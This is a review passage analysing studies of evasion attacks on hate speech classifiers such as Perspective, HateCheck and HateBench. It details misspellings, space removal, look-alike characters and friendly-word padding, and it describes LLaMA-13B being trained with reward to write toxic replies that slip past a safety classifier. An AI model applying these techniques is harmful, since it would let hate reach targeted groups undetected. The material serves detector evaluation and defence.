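Paraphrasing needed by far the fewest queries because it doesn't test words one by one. TextFooler took about 38 seconds per text against Perspective and 61 against OpenAI's endpoint, but less than 2 against TweetHate. Shen and colleagues also ran the search on a surrogate model, which cut queries to the real target to one per text but lowered the success rate.

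The methods that edit individual words or letters changed 10 to 24 percent of the words. Their average similarity scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.92, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for paraphrases. The methods rank differently on fluency, measured by perplexity. DeepWordBug's texts had the highest perplexity against each classifier, between 175 and 214, while the paraphrases ranged from 74 to 112. The GPT-3.5 texts in the collection had an average perplexity of about 38, and the GPT-4 texts about 47.

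### How many successes were real evasions

HateBench then reports a manual check in which three authors judged whether the reworded texts still attacked the same group. They judged 450 versions, produced by applying each of the five methods to 30 original texts against each of the three classifiers. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.788, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

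Multiplying the success rate by the still-hateful rate gives the share of caught texts that became real evasions, meaning they ended up labelled non-hate but were still hateful. The products below are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Still hateful: Perspective | OpenAI | TweetHate | Real evasions: Perspective | OpenAI | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 76.0% | 87.5% | 81.0% | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
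| TextBugger | 84.6% | 88.5% | 100.0% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PWWS | 71.4% | 83.3% | 76.9% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| TextFooler | 73.3% | 92.6% | 85.7% | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 34.8% | 44.4% | 39.1% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The correction is largest for paraphrases. Their success rate against Perspective was 0.824, but only about 0.29 of the texts became real evasions, because most of the paraphrases that got through had lost the hatred or its target and were correctly labeled non-hate. All the paraphrases came from one small language model, BLOOMZ-3B, and a better paraphraser might preserve more of the meaning.

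The multiplication is valid only if the human rates count successful rewordings alone. If they also covered the failures, multiplying would assume that a rewording's chance of passing is unrelated to whether it stays hateful, which is implausible because softening a text helps it pass. Shen and colleagues do not give the denominators, but the percentages suggest that the human rates probably do count only the successes. A rate of 34.8 percent is impossible with 30 texts, since 10 texts would be 33.3 percent and 11 would be 36.7 percent. The only fit with a denominator up to 30 is 8 out of 23, and a success rate of 0.824 predicts about 25 successes among 30 texts. Several other rates also fit denominators close to the expected number of successes, such as 19 out of 25 for DeepWordBug against Perspective.

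The restricted version of TextFooler, which could not change identity terms, produced more real evasions than the unrestricted version. Its success rate against Perspective fell from 96.6 to 85.2 percent, but its still-hateful rate rose from 73.3 to 95.4 percent. Out of 100 caught texts, the unrestricted version would get 97 past Perspective, with 71 still hateful, and the restricted version would get 85 past, with 81 still hateful, so success rate alone would rank the two versions in the wrong order. The restriction also raised the share of real evasions for OpenAI's endpoint, from 90 to 92 percent, and for TweetHate, from 84 to 95 percent.

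These comparisons rest on small samples. If TextFooler's 73.3 percent against Perspective means 22 texts out of 30, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is about 56 to 86 percent. The share of real evasions could then be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.83, which includes the restricted version's 0.81. The share rose against all three classifiers, which makes a real improvement more likely, but its size is uncertain. The gap between paraphrasing and the other methods is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

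The human check also shows the limits of the automatic metrics. Against Perspective, PWWS had the highest METEOR score of the five methods and changed 12 percent of words, compared with 18 percent for TextBugger. Yet people judged only 71.4 percent of its successful rewordings to be still hateful, compared with 84.6 percent of TextBugger's, because replacing even a few words can remove the target of the hate, while readers can still understand many misspelled words.

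After-attack recall needs the same correction. Suppose people find only 75 percent of the 720 successful rewordings in the example still hateful. Removing the other 180 lowers the count of hateful texts from 1,000 to 820. If everything else in the set is still hateful, the classifier catches 180 of those 820, so its recall is 22 percent instead of 18.

### Functional tests

*Functional tests* show which kinds of hate speech a classifier misses, which a single rate cannot do. Each test is a small set of sentences that checks one ability. HateCheck has 29 such tests, with 3,728 sentences in all. They include separate tests for derogatory statements, slurs, profanity and altered spellings.

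HateCheck also contains harmless sentences that share words with hateful ones, such as replies that quote hate speech to condemn it. A pair might be "GROUP are INSULT" and "It is wrong to say that GROUP are INSULT". A classifier that reacts only to the words GROUP and INSULT labels both sentences hate, so it gets half the sentences right but fails the pair. The toy classifier from earlier has this problem. It gives both "GROUP are INSULT" and "GROUP are not INSULT" a score of 0.88, so no threshold can separate them.

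Averages can hide such failures almost entirely. If 29 tests contained equal numbers of sentences, a classifier could fail every sentence in one spelling test and still score 96.6 percent overall. The average alone would not show that one simple kind of edit always evades the classifier.

An average score can also hide differences between targeted groups. On the machine-written texts in HateBench, Perspective's F1 score ranged from 0.667 for texts about gay people to 0.933 for texts about Christians. These texts also differed in content, so the gap can't be attributed to the group's name alone. HateCheck's templates can isolate the effect of the name because they put different groups into the same sentence.

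*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages, with 27 tests for each language except Mandarin, which has 25. It adapts the spelling tests to Arabic and Mandarin script. It drops the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. Functional tests therefore depend on how people express hate in a particular language, and a classifier that does well in English may not do well in other languages.

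HateCheck's sentences are public, so developers can train on them. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, found that such training led the classifier to overfit, or adapt to those particular sentences. Improvements carried over mostly to related tests, while performance on other hate speech data fell. Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's endpoint may also have been trained on HateCheck. They measured an F1 score of 0.999 for it on HateCheck but only 0.632 on a collection of social media comments.

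Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote SASS, a benchmark aimed at Perspective, for *Critical Perspectives*. It has 250 short, unpaired examples in ten categories. Eight categories contain toxic remarks they expected Perspective to miss, such as stereotyping, sarcasm and sexual harassment. The ninth contains harmless remarks they expected it to flag, and the tenth contains neutral sentences. All three authors rated every example independently and used the average as the human score. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught about 9 of the 181 examples they had rated toxic, a recall of 0.05.

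This number is a poor estimate of how often Perspective misses toxic comments in general. In each of the eight toxic categories, Piedras and colleagues wrote 15 of the 25 examples while checking them against Perspective and kept only those that scored below 0.5, which guaranteed 120 misses. They wrote the other ten in each category without checking, but used what they had learned from the first 15.

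SASS also distorts comparisons between Perspective and other systems. GPT-3, a general language model given a few labelled examples, had an F1 score of 0.61 on SASS, compared with Perspective's 0.08. Piedras and colleagues also tested both on 1,000 texts from a separate hate speech benchmark, where GPT-3 scored 0.52 and Perspective scored 0.48. Much of the gap on SASS probably arose because they had selected examples that fooled Perspective but had not done the same for GPT-3.

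SASS identifies specific weaknesses in Perspective. Perspective rated all 18 of the harmless examples with swear words as toxic, and it gave the sexual harassment examples an average score of 21.9 percent, compared with the authors' average rating of 80 percent. But several of the categories, including blackmail and gaslighting, need not involve an identity group, so missing them isn't necessarily a failure to detect hate speech. SASS also doesn't measure evasion directly, because it doesn't pair its sentences with earlier versions that Perspective caught.

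### Why results on hosted classifiers age

An attack success rate applies to one version of a classifier, and researchers testing a hosted service often cannot tell which version they are using. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how much Perspective's scores had changed by rescoring old texts. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that its creators had scored with Perspective before September 2020. In February 2023, 11,676 openings scored above 0.5 for toxicity, down from 21,744. This is a 46 percent drop, although Pozzobon and colleagues report it as 49 percent.

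Some of the score changes were clearly corrections, such as the drop from 0.78 to 0.02 for "Are you developing an IoT product". Scores rose for some openings with swear words buried in longer words, in one case from 0.10 to 0.78. An update that catches disguised swear words is good for moderation, but it can make an older evasion result obsolete. For instance, the best-known misspelling examples for Perspective date from 2017, and Jigsaw has since replaced the model they evaded.

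Updates also make comparisons between systems unreliable. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, used Perspective to score the toxicity of each model's output, but it added models at different times. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved, unchanged outputs of all 37 models. On the main toxicity metric, the scores of 13 models changed and 24 models changed rank, including one OpenAI model that moved from 35th to 23rd.

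If researchers test one rewording method in January and another in June, an update to the classifier in between could account for the difference in evasion rates. An update can also change the denominator of the evasion rate, because the classifier may stop flagging some of the original texts.

HateBench may contain a small example of this. All five of Perspective's success rates fit a total of 119 texts, not 120 (0.966 is 115 out of 119), and those for OpenAI's endpoint fit about 114. TweetHate's rates fit 120. Perhaps the two hosted classifiers no longer flagged a few of the texts when the attacks began, and the attack programs skipped them. Shen and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, and it could have another cause, such as failed requests.

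Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their texts and scores with the date of scoring, and rescore older texts before comparing results. For benchmarks that keep growing, they propose a fixed control set that the maintainers rescore whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore everything.

Researchers will be able to rescore text with Perspective only until 31 December 2026, when Jigsaw shuts the service down. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February. It says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

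Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that closing Perspective will make a recurring problem with reproducing its scores permanent. They found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users select an earlier version, and announced only some of the updates. Researchers who doubt an old result can still test the same texts on the current model, but after the closure nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to recover or verify a score.

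Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often turned Perspective's scores into labels without reporting the threshold they used. Without the threshold, nobody can recalculate an evasion success rate, even from saved scores. Hartmann and colleagues also dispute the claim in Perspective's documentation that a score reflects how many people would find a comment toxic. If they are right, a threshold of 0.8 has no fixed meaning that would carry over to another classifier.

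To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, some of which may no longer be available. Researchers can compare later classifiers against these scores, but the archive cannot replace the service in research on evasion, because an attack like TextFooler needs scores for hundreds of new versions of each text and the archive covers only texts already submitted.

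Hartmann and colleagues want future tools to have permanent, citable versions, and they want researchers to report which version produced each result. They accept that tools need updates as slurs and coded language change. A provider could still keep old models available while improving its current one, so they ask Jigsaw to release its past models.

Moving to another hosted service would not solve the problem, because OpenAI also keeps upgrading its moderation model and, according to Hartmann and colleagues, offers it under a single name that always points to the latest version. For new work, they recommend openly published models with clear version numbers. TweetHate is the only one of HateBench's three targets that researchers can keep a copy of, so the success rates of attacks on it are the only ones that others can be sure of checking against the same model after 2026.

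## Changes to spelling, spacing and individual words

Many evasions change only a few letters, spaces or words. Readers usually understand the result with little effort. The effect on the classifier's score depends on the edit and on whether the classifier processes text as whole words, pieces of words or single characters.

### What each edit does to the input

A word-count model has no entry for a misspelt INSULT, but a character-count model can still match parts of it. The character-based models that Gröndahl and colleagues tested count every run of one to five characters. GROUP contains 15 such runs, and swapping its O and U leaves 6 of them intact. Five of those six are single letters, which occur in almost every text and so give little evidence of whether a text is hateful.

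BERT falls in between. It stores common words as single pieces, but a misspelled word usually matches none of them, so BERT splits it into shorter pieces. In training, those pieces occurred mostly inside other words, so they are poor evidence of an insult. The surrounding words may still reveal the meaning.

Look-alike characters have the same effect without a visible misspelling. A computer stores each character as a number, and the Latin letter "a" has a different number from the Cyrillic letter that looks like it. If someone swaps one for the other, readers see the word they know, but the classifier receives a string that probably never occurred in its training data. Some characters have no width and can split a word invisibly.

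Changes in spacing alter where words begin and end. If INSULT becomes "IN SULT", a word-count model gets two unknown words, while the character-count model still matches 13 of the 20 runs in INSULT. Removing every space turns the whole post into one unknown word. In the toy classifier, this leaves only the constant of −1.0, so the score of "GROUP are INSULT" falls from 0.88 to 0.27. BERT handles missing spaces better because it can often split the joined words into familiar pieces, but it has more difficulty when spaces separate every letter of a word, since only single letters remain.

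As the toy classifier showed, a synonym can replace a strong cue with a weak one, and added friendly words can outweigh the evidence of hate. A spell-checker won't undo a synonym substitution, because the new word is spelled correctly. Negation differs from these edits because a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while hardly changing its cues.

### Hand edits to Perspective's own examples

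Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* that a few keystrokes could lower the scores given by Perspective, which was then new. They took nine toxic sentences about climate change, Brexit and the US election from its demonstration page. In each one they edited the insulting words by hand, for example by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, or putting a dot or spaces inside the word. On 24 February 2017, the original sentences had toxicity scores between 79 and 91 percent, with an average of 85, and the edited ones had scores between 2 and 20 percent, with an average of 14.

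Hosseini and colleagues had access only to the model's scores. The attacker they describe tries different edits until the score drops. Random misspellings were less effective, and Hosseini and colleagues call Perspective "somewhat robust" to them. The nine pairs therefore show that at least one edit worked on each sentence, but not that an ordinary typo would have worked. The search may still be short, because an edit that lowered the score of one sentence was likely to work on the same word in another.

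The nine sentences are mostly political insults, aimed for instance at people who voted for a particular candidate. Few if any would count as hate speech under the United Nations' definition, and the scores measured toxicity, so the experiment didn't test hate speech directly. It does show that Perspective depended on the spelling of insulting words, which matters for hate speech too.

### Seven classifiers and six kinds of edit

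Gröndahl and colleagues automated these hand edits and applied them to the hateful texts in several test sets. Two of their seven classifiers counted characters and were trained on Wikipedia comments labeled for personal attacks. The other five worked with whole words and were trained on tweets. Three of these shared one neural network design but were each trained on a different collection. The fourth was an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word, and the fifth was Davidson and colleagues' three-label word-count model.

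The table shows the F1 score for the hate label before and after each edit. A score of 0 means the classifier caught none of the hateful texts.

| Classifier | Unedited | Letters swapped | Digits for letters | Spaces added | Spaces removed | Common words added | Words from non-hate texts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character counts, logistic | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
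| Character counts, neural | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Word network, Davidson tweets | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Word network, racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Word network, tweets on refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Word LSTM, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
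| Word counts, three labels | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Removing the spaces made every word-based classifier fail, and replacing letters with digits was almost as effective. No edit lowered a character-based classifier's score below 0.47. Adding one space to each word made no difference to the character-based models, but removing all the spaces did. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that these models rely on character sequences that include a space, which show how words begin and end.

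Training data mattered as well as design. Adding common English words lowered the score of the network trained on racist and sexist tweets from 0.76 to 0.64, while the same network trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims fell from 0.69 to 0.18. Added words barely affected the three-label model. Most of its non-hateful training tweets were offensive, so harmless words did little to move a text towards "offensive", its largest non-hate label.

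The F1 scores understate how much hate speech the classifiers lost. F1 can be written as

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{TP + FP + N},$$

where $TP$ is the number of hateful texts caught, $FP$ the number of false positives and $N$ the number of hateful texts in the test set. One normally can't turn a fall in F1 into a fall in detections without more information. Here one can, because the edits changed only hateful texts and left $FP$ and $N$ as they were. If F1 falls from $F$ to $F'$, the share of detections that remains is

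$$\frac{TP'}{TP} = \frac{F'\,(2 - F)}{F\,(2 - F')}.$$

Adding common words lowered the logistic character model's F1 from 0.75 to 0.48, and only 53 percent of its detections remained. The character-based models were much more robust than the word-based ones, but simple additions still made them miss nearly half of what they had caught.

Gröndahl and colleagues used no human judges, so the table has no still-hateful rate. They cite reading research to argue that people recognise words with swapped middle letters or with digits in place of letters. They admit that removing every space has a "marked negative impact" on readability, but they think a reader can recover the sentence and that a determined author would accept the inconvenience. The added words are a less realistic test because the padding was often longer than the tweet. The program appended between 10 and 50 random words, and the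 tweets averaged about 20.

The paper's best-known edit, which gave it its title, removes all the spaces and adds only the word "love" instead of long padding. It lowered the scores of the word-based classifiers to 0.00 or 0.01 and those of the two character-based ones to 0.52 and 0.55. Removing the spaces alone gave scores within 0.02 of these, so adding "love" had almost no effect in these tests.

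The attack includes a friendly word in case removing the spaces isn't enough. Once the spaces are gone, a word-based classifier's label depends on the weight it gives to an unknown word, which an attacker can't know in advance. Suppose the toy classifier had learned a weight of +1.5 for unknown words. The post without spaces would then have a $z$ of 0.5 and a score of 0.62, still above a threshold of 0.5. Adding one FRIENDLY would lower the score to 0.33.

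### The 2017 sentences a year later

Gröndahl and colleagues also tested the nine sentences from 2017 on the 2018 version of Perspective, both unedited and with the original hand edits. Jigsaw had clearly improved the model. The hand-edited sentences now scored between 0.38 and 0.94, averaging 0.72, up from 0.14. One rose from 0.20 to 0.94, almost the same as the unedited version's 0.95.

After the repair, only one of the nine hand edits would still have evaded the classifier at a threshold of 0.5, but six would have at 0.8, the default of the Talk plugin. The unedited sentences all scored at least 0.88, so both thresholds would have caught them. The new scores can't show whether Perspective had become better at misspellings in general or only at the ones in a paper that had been public for a year.

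Removing the spaces and adding "love" brought all nine sentences below 0.40, the upper limit for Perspective's label "unlikely to be considered toxic". Eight of the nine scored either 0.35 or 0.37. Such similar scores for different sentences suggest that Perspective could no longer recognise the content and was returning a score close to a default value. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues had found that most misspelled and random words got a similar score, 34 percent. Nobody tested the two changes separately on Perspective, so it is unclear whether adding "love" helped lower its scores.

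### Why friendly words can hide hate

Making a classifier robust to misspellings doesn't protect it against added words, because every word in the padded text is spelled correctly. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this weakness to a mismatch between hate speech and the way classifiers treat it. Adding hateful words makes a harmless text hateful, but a hateful text can remain hateful after harmless words are added. For example, "GROUP are INSULT" followed by a remark about the weather is still an attack on GROUP, even if a classifier labels it non-hate.

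A classifier that adds up evidence treats both directions alike. In the toy classifier, a text crosses the boundary once the number of added FRIENDLYs exceeds

$$\frac{z(x) - z_\tau}{1.2}.$$

A post that repeats INSULT five times has a $z$ of 10.8, so at a threshold of 0.5 it needs ten friendly words to be classified as non-hate, while "GROUP are INSULT" needed only two. Enough friendly words will get any post past a classifier of this kind, however hateful the post is. In Gröndahl and colleagues' terms, the classifier responds to the prevalence of hateful material when it should respond to its presence.

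One proposed defense is to look only for signs of hate, for example with lists of keywords. Scoring each sentence separately and keeping the highest score could have the same effect, because adding a sentence can't lower the maximum. Friendly words within the hateful sentence could still lower its score.

As an exception to this asymmetry, some additions do make a hateful sentence harmless, such as "It is wrong to say that" in front of the attack. A program that searches only for the attack will wrongly flag the result. Classifiers already do badly on such sentences. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, December 2020) found that Perspective correctly labelled only 15.6 percent of the sentences that quote hate speech to denounce it.

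### Misspellings after 2018

Five of Röttger and colleagues' functional tests, described earlier, cover spelling and spacing. The team ran them on Perspective's "identity attack" score, with a threshold of 0.5, and on two BERT models, one trained on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected and the other on about 100,000 tweets from Founta and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of hateful sentences each classifier caught.

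| Hateful sentences | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 hateful tests | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 |
| Letters missing | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 |
| Space between words missing | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 |
| Spaces between letters | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 |
| Digits for letters | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 |

Perspective had improved greatly since 2017, but it still missed between a tenth and a third of the sentences with altered spelling. For both BERT models, adding spaces between letters caused the most misses, and removing the space between two words caused far fewer. That fits the way BERT splits text, but it is the reverse of the 2018 experiment, where removing spaces made classifiers that worked with whole words fail. However, the 2018 experiment removed every space, while the HateCheck example joins only two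 words. Like the SASS results, these miss rates aren't evasion rates.

The 2018 programs changed every word in a post, which is more than most people would bother to do. In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) limited the edit to one word and asked which word people would choose. Three annotators read 100 hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection and marked the three words in each that they would be most likely to disguise to get it past a filter. Aggarwal and Zesch then applied twelve kinds of disguise to the test tweets and averaged the results over twelve classifiers.

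| Word disguised | Relative fall in F1 for the hate label |
|---|---|
| Any word at random | 3% |
| A random noun, verb, adjective or adverb | 5% |
| A word from existing lists of hateful terms | 11% |
| A word that people would choose | 13% |
| A word that one classifier relies on | 13% |
| Every word | 16% |

Disguising only the word that people would choose caused most of the performance loss that came from disguising every word. Aggarwal and Zesch slightly overstate the threat when they conclude that ordinary users can do almost as much harm as an attacker with full access to the model. They simulated full access with a fixed list of words taken from a single LSTM classifier, which they used against all twelve systems. An attacker who could inspect each model separately would probably do better. The averages also include disguises that could not work, such as alternating capitals, which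 most of the systems removed by converting the text to lower case.

Across the four collections in the study, putting dashes or spaces between letters lowered F1 by 10 to 25 percent, and removing letters lowered it by 9 to 14 percent. Spacing changes also caused errors in later work on other languages. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), a classifier trained on disguised Korean text mislabelled 35 percent of the examples with changes to spacing and syllable structure, and 27 percent of those with respellings that kept the pronunciation. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Polish, reports a score of only 0.41 on hateful sentences with added spaces.

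Random edits reduce a classifier's performance less than edits chosen to fool it. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) tested two classifiers built on RoBERTa by inserting random characters into tweets. At the highest rate, 15 percent, the ordinary version had an F1 of 81.2 percent, and a version with added knowledge about types of hate speech had 85.8 percent. Random insertions mostly fall on words that have little effect on the classification, so this test measures how well a classifier handles careless typing more than how well it resists evasion.

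Surface edits have almost no effect on some recent classifiers. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) describes a detector for harmful Chinese chat, a broader category than hate speech, that was trained to reason through its decisions in a fixed order. Replacing half of the content words with their spelling in Latin letters changed its F1 by about 0.1 percentage points. TextFooler, the most successful attack in the HateBench experiment, succeeded against this detector in only 6 percent of attempts. According to the paper, these tests, on 500 samples, can't show which part of the design accounts for the results.

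General language models also handled altered spelling well early on. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), ChatGPT correctly labelled between 83.5 and 100 percent of hateful sentences with altered spelling or spacing, depending on the language and the edit. But when a sentence quoted hate speech to denounce it, ChatGPT correctly labelled it as non-hateful at most 41 percent of the time, and only 1.4 percent of the time in one language. Every sentence in the spelling tests is hateful, so a classifier that tends to label text as hateful will do well on them whether or not it can recognise the disguised word.

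### Look-alike characters

Look-alike characters come closest to the definition of evasion used in image research, in which people can't tell the altered version from the original. In *Exposing the Achilles’ heel of textual hate speech classifiers* (2024), Aggarwal and Vishwakarma built an attack from look-alike and invisible characters that needs no access to the inside of the model. It cut one classifier's accuracy from 91.8 to 13.1 percent. According to Chai and colleagues, that classifier was built on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT.

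An attack on hateful texts alone could cause a drop of 78.7 percentage points only if at least 79 percent of the test set were hateful, a far higher share than in most collections. The attack probably also made the classifier label harmless texts as hate. That is a serious fault, but it isn't evasion, so the 13.1 percent figure doesn't show how much hate speech the classifier missed.

Whatever the exact rate, the evasions that did occur were probably real, because look-alike characters don't change a post's wording or, if the match is good, its appearance. Synonyms, by contrast, may soften an insult, and misspellings may slow the reader down. Because the wording is unchanged, a program can recover it by converting look-alikes back to ordinary letters. When *Baszta*'s developers did this before scoring, look-alikes no longer changed any of its predictions.

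### Negation

Some studies count negation among the attacks on toxicity classifiers, although inserting "not" usually removes the insult. When Hosseini and colleagues added "not" to the same nine sentences, Perspective's scores fell only from 79–91 percent to 65–84 percent. Perspective would still have flagged all nine sentences at a threshold of 50 percent, and four at 80 percent. The researchers correctly describe these results as false alarms, since the flagged sentences reject an insult and no hate has evaded the filter.

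The problem persisted in the December 2020 tests. Perspective correctly labelled only 3.8 percent of harmless sentences that negate a hateful one, such as statements that no member of GROUP deserves to be harmed. The two copies of BERT were right on 12 to 13 percent. SiftNinja, another commercial classifier, was right on 96.2 percent, but only because it labelled almost everything non-hate. It caught 9 percent of the hateful sentences in the whole test set.

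Negation can help hate speech evade a classifier when it is part of the attack. "GROUP are not FRIENDLY" contains no insulting word, and the toy classifier gives it a $z$ of −1.4 and a score of 0.20. If FRIENDLY stands for something that every human being deserves to be called, the sentence may be just as hostile as "GROUP are INSULT". Röttger and colleagues tested hate of this kind. Perspective detected 96.4 percent of the sentences, and the two copies of BERT detected 85.0 and 60.7 percent. However, Perspective misclassified almost all the sentences in which negation removes the hate.

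In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) write in terms of attack and defence, but the problem they study is almost entirely that of non-toxic text being classified as toxic. They took toxic comments from two of Jigsaw's public test sets and automatically inserted "not" before the words that contributed most to the toxicity. They counted all 800 resulting comments as non-toxic. Perspective classified only 0.3 percent of them that way, or about one comment in each set.

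That figure probably exaggerates Perspective's error. The test counts a comment as non-toxic because a rule inserted "not" into it, rather than because readers judged it non-toxic, and putting "not" in front of a swear word doesn't always produce a denial or even a grammatical sentence. Alexiou and Mertoguno mention that other toxic words remained in some comments, and Perspective was right to flag any that were still abusive. The date of the test is also uncertain. The paper appeared in 2026, but its authors last consulted their web sources in April 2022, so the results may describe a much older version of Perspective.

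Their remedy is a program that sits between the comment and the classifier. It divides the comment into segments that a negation affects and segments that it doesn't, and sends each one to Perspective. If a negated segment has a toxicity score $s_i$ above 0.5, the program reverses it to $1 - s_i$. It then averages the results, weighting each segment by its share of the words:

$$s = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\, t_i, \qquad t_i = \begin{cases} 1 - s_i & \text{if segment } i \text{ is negated and } s_i > 0.5,\\ s_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

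Here $n_i$ is the number of words in segment $i$ and $n$ is the number in the whole comment. A negated insult with a score of 0.93 thus contributes only 0.07. This version labelled 82 percent of the comments in one set and 87 percent in the other as non-toxic. Another version, which estimates the weights from Perspective's own scores, labelled 84 and 86 percent as non-toxic. Replacing the negated words with their antonyms worked less well, with 37 to 42 percent labelled non-toxic.

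These percentages don't measure whether the remedy still catches toxic comments. The test set contained only comments with the intended label "non-toxic", so a program that labelled everything non-toxic would have scored 100 percent.

In Alexiou and Mertoguno's example, Perspective gave a negated sentence a score of 0.80, and the remedy lowered it to 0.107. Averaging the segments without reversing any scores lowered it to 0.198, so most of the drop came from averaging the insult's score with those of the harmless words around it. The program would also split and average a hateful comment that contained a harmless negation elsewhere, and the harmless parts could then lower the comment's score, much as added friendly words do.

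## Hostility expressed by implication

A text can demean a group without using an insulting word. *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of labelled Persian tweets, defines *implicit hate* as hostility without slurs or open statements of hatred. Such hostility often relies on cultural knowledge, metaphor, sarcasm, insinuation or arguments for exclusion, and the reader has to supply part of the meaning.

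A writer can insinuate a claim by placing two facts side by side and leaving the reader to connect them. "GROUP moved in last spring, and HARM began in the summer" does not state that GROUP caused HARM, but most readers will infer it. *Latent Hatred* (2021) introduced a collection of implicitly hateful tweets. Of the instances it analysed, 19 percent expressed hostility through the relation between harmless-looking clauses, and 7 percent used heavy metaphor.

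Writers can hide an accusation in a question's false premise. Anyone who offers a reason in answer to "Why do GROUP always cause HARM?" has accepted that they do. Irony turns praise into its opposite, as when someone posts "How FRIENDLY GROUP are" under news of a crime. A seemingly reasoned argument combines a value that most people share with a claim about GROUP, and leaves readers to conclude that their town should keep GROUP out.

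The toy classifier misses all of these. If HARM has no weight, the insinuation has a $z$ of −0.2 and a score of 0.45, because GROUP is the only word that affects the score. The ironic praise scores 0.20. A threshold of 0.45 would flag the insinuation, but it would also flag "GROUP live near the station", which has the same score. The real models tested in *Latent Hatred* also labelled too many tweets hateful when the tweets contained the name of a group.

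Spelling correction can restore a misspelt insult, but it doesn't help when hostility is implied, because the text never states it. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), which proposes a detector for implicit hate, sorts texts by what a reader needs to judge whether they are hateful: the surface meaning alone, the identity of a hidden target, or missing context. Without that context, even someone who understands the text perfectly might not be able to decide.

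Many kinds of classifiers have more trouble detecting implicit hate than explicit hate. Nge, Su and Wilson (2026) confirmed this in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* for classifiers ranging from word-count models to large language models.

### A model rewarded for implicit toxicity

*Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model could learn to produce implicitly toxic text in quantity. The researchers had LLaMA-13B reply to messages that people had written to provoke chatbots. They first trained it on examples of implicitly toxic replies, then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a high reward. The reward favoured implicitly toxic replies over openly toxic or harmless ones, and it fell when BAD, a classifier built on RoBERTa,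 labelled a reply toxic.

Three annotators, all students of English, judged each reply, and the success rate counts only replies that they found toxic. After reinforcement learning, this rate rose from 64.29 to 90.16 percent against BAD (the paper's abstract gives 90.04) and from 58.34 to 62.85 percent against Davinci003, an OpenAI language model that the researchers instructed to act as a classifier. Each classifier's average toxicity confidence for the final model's toxic replies was below 0.2.

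The test used 311 messages, and the annotators found 54 percent of the replies toxic before the reinforcement learning and 59 percent after it, so each miss rate is based on fewer than 200 replies. The increase against BAD is still much too large to be chance. The increase against Davinci003 is 4.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −6 to +15, so it may not be real. It would be unsurprising if only the increase against BAD were real, since the reward penalised detection by BAD and did not involve Davinci003. Perspective's miss rate could hardly rise, as it already missed 97 percent of the toxic replies before the reinforcement learning.

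When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for getting past BAD, it mostly learned to write harmless replies. The success rate alone would not have shown this, since its average over five classifiers was 86.3 percent, compared with 86.6 percent under the full reward. But annotators found only 21 percent of the replies toxic, compared with 59 percent under the full reward. About 18 in 100 replies were both toxic and missed by an average classifier, down from 51.

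Toxicity in this experiment is also much broader than hate speech. Only 30 percent of the final model's toxic replies fell under "unfairness and discrimination", and the largest category, at 39 percent, was remarks that offended the other person in the conversation. The model wrote new replies instead of rewording texts that a classifier had caught, so the misses are false negatives but not evasions in the strict sense.

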